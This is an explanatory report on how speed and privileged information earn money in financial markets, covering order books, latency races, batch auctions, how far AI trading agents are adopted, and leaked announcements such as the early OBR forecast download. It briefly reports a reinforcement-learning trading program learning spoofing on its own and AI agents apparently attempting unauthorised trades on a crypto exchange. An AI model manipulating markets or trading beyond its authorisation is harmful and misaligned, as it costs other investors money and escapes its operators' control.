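# Risks of AI agents exploiting speed and privileged information in financial markets

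## Orders, delays and information in electronic markets

Traders can profit by reacting to public news faster than everyone else or by using information that the rest of the market cannot get. About two decades ago, fast computer programs took over trading on public news, while insider-trading law developed around people who misuse secrets. AI agents could in principle trade quickly on news and also misuse secrets. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as search, code and order entry. Inside a bank, an agent might read a confidential memo and send an order within the same minute. Who would be responsible for that trade, and whether anyone would notice it, depends on how markets work, what the law requires and what agents do when they have the chance.

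### The order book

Most electronic exchanges bring buyers and sellers together through an order book, a running list of the prices at which people have offered to trade. A limit order names a price and waits on the list until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order names no price and trades at once against the best offers waiting on the other side. Here is a small book for one share:

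| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 400 |

The bid is the highest price any buyer will pay, here $10.00, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, here $10.02. The spread is the difference between them, two cents. A market order to buy 300 shares would take the 200 offered at $10.02 and then 100 at $10.03, making $10.03 the new ask.

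Suppose one firm posted both the $10.00 bid and the $10.02 ask. That firm is a market maker, which continuously offers to buy and to sell and makes its money from the difference between the two prices. If a pension fund sells it 200 shares and a saver then buys 200 from it, the firm earns $4 and ends the day with no shares.

A market maker risks losing money when it trades with someone who knows more. Suppose it is offering 200 shares at $10.02 when the company announces a contract that makes each share worth $10.50. Until the market maker cancels the offer, it is a stale quote, meaning one that still stands after news has made its price wrong. A trader who buys all 200 shares gains 48 cents on each, and the market maker loses $96. To recover that loss at two cents a share, it must buy and sell 4,800 shares with people who have no special information.

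If the ask is *s* above the middle of the spread, the price jumps by *J*, and a fraction *p* of buyers already know about the jump, the market maker loses *J* − *s* per share to an informed buyer and earns *s* from anyone else. It breaks even when *p*(*J* − *s*) = (1 − *p*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* = *pJ*. In the example, *s* is one cent and *J* is 49 cents, so the firm can break even with at most one informed buyer in 49. If that fraction doubles, the firm has to double its spread or stop quoting, and then the pension fund and the saver pay more as well.

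Economists call this problem adverse selection. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes how market makers that use AI to predict prices better face less risk of trading against better-informed people and can therefore quote narrower spreads. The loss in the example is $96 whether the buyer read the announcement a moment before the market maker or heard about the contract from a relative on the board, and the trade looks the same in the order book either way.

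### Latency

Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response to it, which may be an order, a cancellation or a price update. It includes the time the news takes to reach the trader, the time a person or program takes to work out what it means, and the time the response takes to reach the exchange and wait in the queue there.

Delays in electronic markets vary by a factor of more than a million. Specialist firms rent space for their computers beside the exchange's own and respond to a price change within microseconds (millionths of a second). Light travels only about 300 metres in a microsecond, so distance matters. A signal between Chicago and the exchanges' data centres near New York takes about four milliseconds (thousandths of a second), even on a straight path through the air. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and several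 seconds to read a headline and decide how to respond. Orders from a retail investor's phone pass through an app and a broker before they reach a venue, which can take from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. On a blockchain, a trade must also wait for the network to add its next batch of transactions, which alone takes seconds on some networks.

A language model typically takes between half a second and several minutes to read a document and answer a question about it. An AI agent that reasons before acting therefore cannot win a race decided in microseconds. It has a better chance on a slow venue, or when the news is a long court ruling that a simple program cannot interpret. Speed may also matter less than it used to. AFM observes that trading firms' competitive edge is moving from latency towards the quality of their models and the computing power behind them.

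### Fast reactions, early copies and secrets

Three different advantages hide behind the phrase "knowing first", and the law treats them differently.

- **Reacting faster to public news.** A central bank publishes an interest-rate decision at two o'clock, and a program that reads it in microseconds buys before other traders have changed their quotes. Such latency arbitrage, which means profiting from stale quotes, is generally lawful when the news really is public.
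- **Receiving an announcement before its release.** A trader gets a copy of a company's earnings statement ten minutes before the company publishes it. Whether trading on it is lawful depends on how the trader came by the copy and on who agreed to the early access.
- **Holding confidential information.** A banker who advises on a takeover knows the price that the bidder will offer next week. Trading on that knowledge is the textbook case of insider trading, although the legal tests differ from country to country.

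Early copies and secrets are both privileged information, because some traders can get them when others cannot. Only some privileged information is inside information in the legal sense, which covers confidential facts that would move a price if published. The US legal term is "material nonpublic information". For example, a hedge fund that buys satellite photographs of supermarket car parks knows something its rivals may not, but it has not betrayed a confidence.

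Some knowledge doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories because a trader has inferred it. AFM describes how large institutional orders often leave a footprint in the market, such as steady buying pressure, while brokers work them through the order book. A program that learns to recognise this footprint can buy first and push the price up before the institution has finished, all without inside information. The harm to the institution resembles that of a leak. This will matter for surveillance, since a suspiciously early trade may be based on secret information or on pattern recognition.

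### Rules, rewards and language models

News stories use "AI trading" to describe at least three kinds of program. One is the rule-based trading algorithm, which follows rules its programmers wrote. It might sell a large holding over the day in proportion to other traders' volume, or cancel all its quotes when a related price moves by more than a set amount. Anyone with the code can find the rule that produced an order.

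In reinforcement learning, the designers specify a reward, such as a low average cost for buying a million shares, but don't write the strategy. The program tries actions, measures the results and repeats those that earn a higher reward. AFM points out that a program assigned to sell shares may discover that placing buy orders first attracts other buyers and lifts the price. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, and the program can learn it without anyone intending it to.

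An AI agent takes a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, splits such a system into four layers: one gathers data, one reasons about them, one turns the reasoning into a strategy, and one executes the strategy under controls. Gong sorts financial automation into algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic generations, and argues that the difference between them is how much of the decision process the machine covers. Making a price predictor more accurate does not extend it to other parts of that process, whereas an agent may find a document, interpret it, choose a trade and place it.

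A slow AI agent can also direct a fast trading algorithm. A white paper from LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's parent company, which sells trading systems, describes a trader who types "buy $50m USDMXN spot, minimise market impact" (an order for dollars against Mexican pesos). An AI layer then decides whether to ask dealers for quotes or hand the order to an algorithm, and it picks the venue. The underlying infrastructure stays the same. The language model may take seconds to choose, while the algorithm works at its usual speed. Two decades of research on high-speed trading therefore cover the tools an agent might use, but not much about how it would choose to use them.

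### How far AI agents trade in late 2026

Financial institutions use AI agents widely but seldom let them trade on their own. The most recent official evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. In *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, an October report on the survey, Jakubowski (2026) writes that AI of some kind is now normal at UK firms but its use in autonomous trading remains limited. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times, some 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. These figures are uncertain because only about 100 firms completed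 the whole questionnaire and they described themselves, so 2% may mean two firms.

The same report lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among institutions that do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. This restriction presumably does not cover conventional trading algorithms, which large banks and hedge funds run all day.

The findings for asset managers are similar. Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026) reports on a February survey of 131 managers. Of these, 55% had built AI into at least one investment process, and 5% gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades. The share giving AI authority over trades may be lower than 5%, because that figure includes systems that only recommend. Lyudvig's *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (2026) reported in late November that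 nearly half of the firms in another survey had generative AI in production, also with little autonomy.

The reliability of these percentages is doubtful because firms do not share a definition of an agent. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating banks' adoption claims sceptically for that reason. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), respondents reported wider use of generative and agentic AI than of supervised learning, the ordinary statistical technique behind many older prediction systems. The school suggests that ready-made products are easier to adopt, but loose labelling could also explain the result.

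The Swiss bank UBS is an example of supervised use. According to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, agents there gather internal information from meetings, accounts and e-mails, alert the bank's advisers, and can execute a trade once an adviser approves it. That approval is the one human decision between an agent's access to internal information and a trade.

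In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that institutional traders were confident the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. These traders have a stake in the answer, and some of their bosses sound less sure. *AI could shrink trader roles*, a June article from the trade publication Risk.net, quotes one senior figure who wonders whether a desk would rather have ten traders, or eight agents supervised by an AI engineer and a risk manager.

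In April 2026, AFM assessed that fully autonomous trading by AI agents "is not widespread" and that human approvals and governance typically still apply. It also attributes this to brokers and venues' access controls, which keep agents from entering markets freely, but worries that growing autonomy will tempt people to build unauthorised routes around them. Gong likewise expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants and tightly limited execution tools.

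In May, a month after AFM published, the US retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to dedicated trading accounts. Robinhood (2026) announced that by late September more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account per day, but checking a price counts as a use, so we can't infer the number of trades from this figure. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) reports that the company has roughly 29 million users, which means about one customer in 200 has opened such an account.

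Robinhood also announced a version of the agents inside its app. The customer approves each trade by default but can switch that approval off, and a planned feature will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. For $10 a month or less, customers will be able to give their agents data on trades by members of Congress, social-media posts or satellite data. This kind of privileged information is legal to buy, and hedge funds used to be its main buyers. The investors with the least compliance staff may therefore give agents the most freedom, although a retail agent has access to far fewer corporate secrets than one inside a bank.

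Ang reports that the cryptocurrency exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit also offer agentic trading features. Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics company Nansen, told Ang that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028, but that the turning point has not come yet and is more likely in 2027. According to the research lab Transluce, AI agents repeatedly tried to submit trades on the crypto exchange Quidax on September 19 and 20, in what Ang describes as an attack. The trades failed.

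## How fast traders profit from out-of-date prices

AI agents are too slow to win races to trade on out-of-date prices. But trading by the specialist firms that do compete provides the best evidence of how much money a head start makes, who loses that money, and whether new market rules can remove the advantage.

### One race, message by message

Consider a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Its shares trade near New York, while futures on the same index trade in Chicago, so when the futures price jumps, the fund's price should too. Suppose a market maker, firm A, is bidding $600.00 for the fund's shares and offering 500 of them at $600.01. Two other fast firms, B and C, are watching.

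1. A large order in Chicago pushes the futures price up by the equivalent of 5 cents per fund share.
2. The new price reaches all three firms' computers near New York about four milliseconds later, at almost the same moment.
3. Firm A sends a message to cancel its offer at $600.01. B and C each send an order to buy 500 shares at $600.01, marked "immediate or cancel", which tells the exchange to fill the order at once or discard it.
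4. The exchange puts the three messages in a single queue and processes them one at a time.
5. B's order happens to come first, so B buys the 500 shares. The exchange then notifies A that its cancellation came too late, and discards C's order.

The middle of the spread should now be $600.055 instead of $600.005, so B has gained 4.5 cents a share, or $22.50, at A's expense. Traders call this sniping. If A's cancellation had come first, nobody would have traded, but with three equally fast firms that happens only one time in three. All three firms knew the same public fact, so sniping is not normally insider trading.

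Firms spend heavily to get their orders in ahead of others. For example, a private cable between Chicago and New York cost $300 million in 2010 (Romero, 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). Microwave links have since overtaken cables, and the fastest firms now run their trading rules on purpose-built chips.

A trader who sees prices late may not know that faster traders are already acting on newer ones. US exchanges sell direct data feeds, while a central processor combines their prices into a slower public feed. According to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), buyers of the direct feeds see a new quote within tens of microseconds, but users of the combined feed waited about 1,128 microseconds in a sample from 2015 and 2016. The combined feed has become faster since then. The paper also cites research on dark pools, which are private venues that hide waiting orders and often copy their prices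 from a public exchange. The research found that when the copied price was out of date, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs send and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second) were on the profitable side 96% to 99% of the time.

### The Budish–Cramton–Shim model

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that the race to trade on out-of-date prices results from the exchange's rules. Continuous trading requires the exchange to process messages one at a time, so someone wins even when everybody learns the news together and reacts equally fast.

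In their model, everyone can see what an asset is worth, and that value jumps at random moments. Investors also arrive at random, and each wants to buy or sell one share immediately. There are *N* equally fast trading firms. One of them posts quotes as the market maker and the other *N* − 1 wait to snipe. In equilibrium:

λ_invest · *s*/2 = λ_jump · Pr(*J* > *s*/2) · E[*J* − *s*/2 | *J* > *s*/2]

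The symbols have these meanings:

- λ_invest is the average number of investors who trade per minute.
- *s* is the whole spread, so an investor pays *s*/2 more or less than the asset is worth. (The break-even formula in the previous section used *s* for half the spread.)
- λ_jump is the average number of jumps in value per minute.
- *J* is the size of a jump, whether up or down.
- Pr(*J* > *s*/2) is the probability that a jump is large enough to make sniping profitable.
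- E[*J* − *s*/2 | *J* > *s*/2] is the sniper's average profit per share from a jump of that size.

The left side is what investors pay the market maker each minute. The right side, *π*, is the total prize from sniping. When a jump comes, the market maker cancels in time with probability 1/*N* and otherwise gets sniped, so its net income is λ_invest · *s*/2 − *π*(*N* − 1)/*N*. Each sniper wins with probability 1/*N*, so it earns *π*/*N* on average. If one role paid better, firms would switch to it, so the two incomes must be equal. Setting them equal gives the equation above, which does not depend on *N*.

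Suppose ten investors trade each minute and the value jumps once a minute by 5 cents. The equation becomes 10 · *s*/2 = 5 − *s*/2, so the spread *s* is 10/11 of a cent, or about 0.91 cents. Investors pay about 4.55 cents a minute in total, which is also the size of the prize. With five firms, the market maker collects 4.55 cents, loses 3.64 to snipers on average and keeps 0.91, which is also what each sniper makes. With ten firms, each firm makes half as much, but the spread and the total prize stay the same. Two jumps a minute would widen the spread to 1.67 cents.

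The market maker in this example has no running costs and never trades with anyone who has private information, so without sniping, competition would push its spread to zero.

The equation has no term for speed. If one firm buys a faster link, it wins every race until its rivals buy the same link, and then each firm again wins one race in *N*. Prices still jump as far and as often as before, so the prize hasn't changed, but every firm has paid for a link. Firms keep spending on speed until the cost equals the prize, and investors pay for all of it through the spread.

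Budish and colleagues studied the trade that exploits price gaps between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. They found that competition had raised the speed a firm needed to catch these gaps, but had not made them smaller or rarer. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

In some markets, the profit available to fast traders changes over time. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracks a strategy on cryptocurrency exchanges that makes two linked trades in quick succession. On Binance, the typical gap between the two trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10, and the profit from each pair also fell. The paper suggests that competition explains both trends. If so, arbitrageurs may sometimes shrink the price differences they profit from. In the model, by contrast, price jumps have outside causes and don't respond to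 competition.

Exchange speed can also matter in ways the model omits. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) summarises work by Menkveld and Zoican, in which a faster exchange lets market makers update out-of-date quotes sooner but also exposes them to more sniping. In their model, a faster exchange widens the spread only if news arrives often compared with how often ordinary investors arrive to trade.

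### Measuring the races in London

Ordinary market data can't show a race, because they record only messages that change the order book. In the example above, they would include B's purchase but not A's late cancellation or C's failed order. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the complete message traffic between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the notices sent to traders who were too late. The Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain these records, which contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015, for the 350 largest companies on the exchange.

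A group of messages counted as a race if it met four conditions. At least two traders had to act on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the book. At least one of them had to try to take the quote. At least one message had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The messages also had to arrive at the same time, which is harder to define because a precise enough clock can separate any two messages.

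Aquilina and colleagues treated two messages as simultaneous if the second arrived too soon for its sender to have seen what happened to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to answer a message, and the quickest firms needed at least another 29 to react to the answer. They therefore used a window that averaged about 200 microseconds to decide which messages were simultaneous, and capped it at 500.

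The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the UK's hundred largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, only one or two pairs a day would be as close together as those in a race. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message arrived slightly after a losing one but passed through the exchange's own computers sooner. A stock's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but contained about 22% of its trading volume.

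Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses in these races. They did about 80% of the successful sniping but had posted only 42% of the quotes that were sniped. Slower participants had posted the other 58%, and they tried to cancel within the window in fewer than 8% of the races over their quotes, compared with 35% for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues guess that a slower firm often learns that its quote is stale only when the exchange reports that someone has taken it. An AI agent that leaves limit orders in the book while it spends ten seconds reasoning would be in the same position. At these speeds, agents are more likely to lose money to snipers than to profit from sniping, unless they hand their orders to a faster program.

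The average race was worth only about half a tick per share (a tick is the smallest price step the exchange allows), or roughly £2 in total. About one winner in five had a loss a second later. But there were about 71,000 races a day across the 350 stocks, and their profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one percent) of all trading volume, or 0.53 basis points of the volume outside races. That is about 50p on a £10,000 trade.

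Traders in the sample typically paid about 3.2 basis points more than the middle of the spread when they bought, or received that much less when they sold. Since 0.53 basis points is about 17% of 3.2, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating these races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. The estimate relies on the model's assumption that competition forces market makers to pass their savings on to investors.

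They put the total prize at about £60 million a year in the UK and on the order of $5 billion in the world's stock markets. The global figure is the least secure, because it applies London's rate to exchanges in New York, Shenzhen and Tokyo that work differently. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where mechanical links between prices are common. The results vary a great deal with the definition of "the same time":

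| Measure | Within 50 microseconds | Main estimate | Within 3 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races per FTSE 100 stock per day | 297 | 537 | 800 |
| Share of trading volume in races | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Cost as a share of all volume (basis points) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Fall in trading costs without races | 7% | 17% | 42% |
| Prize in world stock markets, 2018 | $2.3 billion | $4.8 billion | $8.4 billion |

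The wider window includes races among firms that are fast but not the fastest. It is also more likely to include traders who were responding to different news.

### Newer measurements

The London data are eleven years old, and more recent studies have mostly lacked messages from traders who lost the race. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines the public data feed of CME, the Chicago futures exchange, where orders often arrive within microseconds of one another. It treats races as the leading explanation but can't confirm this without every participant's order-entry times. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) has the same limitation and notes that competition must be greater than public data show. It puts a high-frequency system's decision time at a few microseconds, so most of the observed delay comes from the network and the exchange.

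Researchers can avoid this problem by counting opportunities instead of races. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) records an opportunity whenever the midpoint of the spread rises more than one cent above the previous ask or falls more than one cent below the previous bid. This method needs only ordinary quote data, so researchers can apply it to many more stocks. However, it doesn't show whether anyone was able to trade at the old price, so it can't replace the London estimate of profits.

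Recent evidence also suggests that fast firms still respond to tiny delays. The Shenzhen Stock Exchange sends out its data through several channels, and in the rush after the market opens, some deliver it sooner than others. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026) used these differences in October and November 2025 as a natural experiment. When the data arrived sooner, the paper's measure of high-frequency trading rose. The measure is a proxy inferred from order patterns, and it doesn't show how much the firms earned.

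### Do fast traders help or harm investors?

Defenders of high-frequency trading can point to lower trading costs. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes the early evidence as largely favourable. Hendershott and colleagues found in 2011 that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. In 2014, Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors.

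Critics mostly accept these findings but dispute what they imply. Aquilina and colleagues agree that computers made trading cheaper, but note that most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. They object to the race for speed, which a market could end while keeping its automated market makers. Evidence that markets work better with computers than with floor traders therefore doesn't show whether the last few microseconds of speed do any good.

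A sniper does help to correct the price. When firm B bought the stale offer, the fund's price moved into line with the price in Chicago. But firm A was trying to correct the same price at the same moment, so the public got an accurate price at most some microseconds sooner. That seems a small benefit compared with the harm of a wider spread, though it would be larger if market makers were slow to notice news and only snipers were watching.

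The two sides also disagree about whether the sums matter. An industry lobbyist called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth", while the author Michael Lewis called the market "rigged". Aquilina and colleagues find some truth in both views, because households saving for retirement needn't worry about half a basis point, but large investors lose meaningful amounts to a handful of firms. A replication by other researchers would be especially valuable, since Budish helped develop both the model and the measurement and has long campaigned for the remedy.

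*From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) expresses doubt that spending on speed is a waste in the long run, and argues that price stability should be the main concern. The worst known failure of this stability is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Aldridge cites research by Kirilenko and colleagues which found that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse as willing buyers disappeared.

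In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that their remedy would also make small crashes of this kind less likely, because market makers who don't fear snipers would offer to trade more shares. But according to calculations in the 2015 paper, auctions would have to be five minutes to an hour apart to noticeably reduce the effect of large orders on prices, and gaps that long would create other problems.

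### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. If traders want more shares at that price than are available, the exchange divides the available shares among them, and arriving earlier within the interval gives no advantage.

In the earlier example, firm A would usually have until the end of the interval to cancel its offer. If it missed the deadline, B and C would still have to compete on price. If B bid $600.03, C would gain by bidding $600.04, and they would keep outbidding each other until the price came close to the new value of $600.055. A would sell at about that price instead of $600.01 and lose almost nothing. Sniping would still work if the news came so late in the interval that only the fastest firm could react. If that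 firm had a lead of 100 microseconds and auctions ran every tenth of a second, this window would be a thousandth of each interval.

This protection delays trading, because traders have to wait for the next auction to act on new information. Aldridge reports a simulation from her earlier work in which a continuous exchange produced 52% more benefit for traders than batch auctions did, partly because even the most urgent traders had to wait in the auctions. But the average wait is half the interval between auctions. In the auctions that Budish and colleagues suggest, that would be only 50 milliseconds, which an institution buying shares over a whole day would hardly notice.

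Taiwan provides the best evidence from a large market, although it moved in the opposite direction. The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran auctions every five seconds until March 23, 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. The exchange explained in its newsletter, The Taiwan Monthly, that other major markets already traded continuously and that it expected better efficiency and transparency.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares Taiwan's 100 largest companies with similar stocks in South Korea before and after Taiwan switched to continuous trading. Market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, as the theory predicts. Their other costs and profits fell, but by less, so trading became more expensive overall. The increase was concentrated in heavily traded stocks, while the two effects cancelled out in the least traded third of the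 sample. Some measures of how accurately prices reflected information improved and others got worse. The switch coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which the Korean comparison can only partly correct for.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) assessed the same event much more favourably. It reported that the number of shares on offer more than doubled, and rose four- to fivefold in the most liquid stocks, while spreads narrowed. Citadel Securities is one of the world's largest electronic market makers, so it has an interest in continuous trading. A more recent study by Lee and colleagues, summarised by Aldridge, found that trading conditions and price accuracy improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, while price accuracy changed little for large ones. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual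 investors in smaller stocks lost more.

These results conflict less than they appear to, though they still differ on spreads in the largest stocks. Races are most common in heavily traded stocks, where Indriawan and colleagues found the higher costs, while thinly traded stocks seem to benefit more from continuous trading. Taiwan's auctions were also five seconds apart, fifty times the interval Budish and colleagues propose, so the delays hurt investors more. Some language models can read a headline and place an order within five seconds, so long intervals could let AI agents compete on how well they interpret news.

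European venues run periodic auctions beside continuous trading. According to Aldridge, a 2019 review by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions took their price from a reference set elsewhere. About 80% of trades took place at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. Such auctions may protect the investors who use them, but they don't show how an auction would work if it had to find the price by itself. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) describes ESMA's April 2026 call for evidence, which documents a shift between 2022 and 2025 from open continuous trading to frequent batch auctions, closing auctions and dealers who trade directly with their customers.

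Batch auctions may suit electricity markets better than stock markets. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) cites an analysis of real data from Germany's continuous electricity market. The analysis estimated that batch auctions would reduce trading volume but make prices less noisy and lower trading costs.

Even so, *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) observes that the major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions. Turquoise, a London Stock Exchange platform, came close with auctions at random times every few seconds. The US exchange group Cboe won approval in 2021 to hold periodic auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading there too. Indriawan and colleagues offer a plausible reason for this reluctance. Trading volume rose in Taiwan after the switch to continuous trading, probably because snipers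 were trading more. Exchanges earn money from volume, so an exchange that ended the race would lose some income.

### Speed bumps

An exchange with a speed bump still trades continuously but delays some messages for a fixed time. The US exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. This helps traders whose orders automatically follow prices on other exchanges, because IEX can update those orders itself while the sniper's message is still waiting. It would not have helped firm A in the race described earlier, because A's cancellation and B's order would have waited equally long.

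Other exchanges have proposed delaying only the orders that take quotes, so that market makers have time to cancel. The Chicago Stock Exchange suggested this in 2016, and Cboe's EDGA exchange and ICE Futures followed in 2019. Aquilina and colleagues see no broad consensus among regulators about whether such rules are appropriate. Their data suggest that the length of the delay would matter a lot. When firms outside the top six did try to cancel a stale quote in London, about 86% of their attempts arrived within three milliseconds of the start of the race. A 350-microsecond delay would have been too short for many of those attempts.

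A one-sided delay can hurt ordinary investors, because a market maker can use the extra time to withdraw an offer that an investor has already tried to accept. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* describes a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay on one venue concentrates informed trading on its faster rival. Market makers there would then need wider spreads to protect themselves. Some prediction markets instead charge fees to discourage fast traders.

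## How announcements reach some traders early

Batch auctions and speed bumps help when all traders receive the same news at the same moment, but traders often receive it at different times. A company's earnings or a government's inflation figure is stored on somebody's computer for hours or weeks before its release, and some traders have obtained such announcements seconds or minutes before everyone else. A few minutes is enough for a person to read a document and trade on it, so it is also enough for an AI agent.

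### From draft to data feed

A scheduled announcement usually goes through five steps, although publishers skip or combine some of them.

1. Staff write the text and settle the figures. A small circle knows the contents, sometimes for weeks.
2. The publisher may share the finished text under embargo, which means that journalists or a press-release service receive it early and agree to hold it until a set time.
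3. Web staff upload the files to a server so that they are ready to go live.
4. At the release time, the publisher distributes the announcement through websites, newswires and broadcasts, which run at different speeds.
5. Data companies turn the main numbers into a machine-readable feed, so that a trading algorithm can act on them without interpreting a document.

Announcements have escaped early at every one of these steps.

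### Drafts and embargoed copies

The UK Treasury shares draft Budget measures only with officials who need to know them. It keeps lists of the people with access to the most sensitive material and gives some measures code names. But on November 13, 2025, thirteen days before the Budget, the Financial Times reported that the government had dropped a plan to raise income tax rates. According to HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026), investigators interviewed more than 60 officials, ministers and advisers without finding the source. The newspaper's readers all learned the news at the same time, so only the source, the journalists and anyone they told had a head start.

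An embargo increases the number of people who see a figure before its public release. Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues (2017), in *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, asked the publishers of US economic statistics how they release their figures. Of 20 announcements that moved markets, publishers gave 13 to journalists in a guarded "lock-up room", usually 30 or 60 minutes early. They sent three to journalists electronically with only a request to keep them confidential, and shared four with nobody outside the publisher before release.

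The lock-up rooms were not fully secure. At the US Department of Labor, a wire service accidentally transmitted data during the lock-up, and someone used a phone that should have been in a storage container. News organisations had also installed computers that officials could not fully check. The department eventually expelled an outlet called Need to Know News after realising that its business was sending data to financial firms over high-speed connections.

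Companies often send their earnings announcements to a newswire shortly before publication, and criminals have exploited this gap. In August 2015, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, charged 32 defendants over a hacking scheme that had lasted five years. The SEC (2015) alleged that two Ukrainian hackers broke into at least two newswires, stole hundreds of earnings announcements and passed them to traders in several countries, who made more than $100 million.

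On May 1, 2013, a newswire held a company's profit warning for 36 minutes before releasing it. Traders began betting against the shares ten minutes after the company sent the warning, and made $511,000 when the price fell. The regulator had recovered more than $52 million by May 2016, according to *Trader Agrees to Settle Claims Relating to Hacked News Release Scheme* (2016). US courts had already considered whether trading on hacked information counts as securities fraud in SEC v. Dorozhko.

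### Files uploaded too soon

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is the official forecaster whose report accompanies each Budget. On November 26, 2025, it planned to publish as soon as the Chancellor, the UK's finance minister, finished speaking, which she did at 13:38. Its web developer uploaded the file about two hours earlier. Anyone with the web address could open it, though staff believed it was in a private area, and the address followed "a clear pattern" from earlier reports, as the BBC (2025) explained.

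The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, later reconstructed the episode from web logs. Its report, *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), lists 534 failed requests for the file before the upload, the first at 15:22 the previous afternoon. Of these, 520 came from software with the same unusual signature, through four internet addresses at one provider. Apart from two pauses of several hours, the requests came every 60 to 90 seconds, so the NCSC thinks it highly likely that a program was making them. At 11:35:17, one of those four addresses downloaded the complete forecast.

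Reuters published the first headline at 11:41. By then the logs had recorded 13 downloads. Two were previews that Microsoft Teams and WhatsApp generate when somebody shares a link, so people were already passing the address around. Staff renamed the file at 12:07, but the network that speeds up delivery of the site kept serving stored copies to some readers until 16:16. The NCSC counted at least 24,701 downloads, while the OBR's first investigation had counted only 43 because it lacked that network's logs.

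The first reader therefore had access six minutes before the first headline, an hour before the Chancellor's speech began and two hours before the planned release. Nobody has publicly identified that reader. The Treasury's working hypothesis is that the 520 requests came from one person or organisation, or from several linked ones.

Jackson (2025), in *Gilts swing as Budget reveals more fiscal headroom but growth downgrades*, reported that the yield on ten-year UK government bonds fell from 4.500% to 4.419% within minutes of the leak, then climbed again. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 0.65%. Someone who bought £10 million of bonds before the headline and sold when the yield reached 4.419% could have made about £65,000, though web logs can't show whether anyone did.

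The same weakness had already exposed the OBR's March 2025 forecast. The NCSC found 16 early downloads, all while the Chancellor was speaking, and Reuters has said publicly that it had early access. Reuters sent alerts that day, but the Treasury found no evidence that the OBR, the Treasury or rival newsrooms noticed them. The weakness remained for another eight months.

The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned after the November failure (OBR, 2025). The Treasury arranged to publish the next forecast on GOV.UK, the government's main website, which has built-in tools for timed releases. The OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) describes interim arrangements that use both GOV.UK and the OBR's own site.

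The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also released inflation and jobs data at improper times in 2024, and in June 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general found that it still needed more safeguards, according to *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (Revell, 2026).

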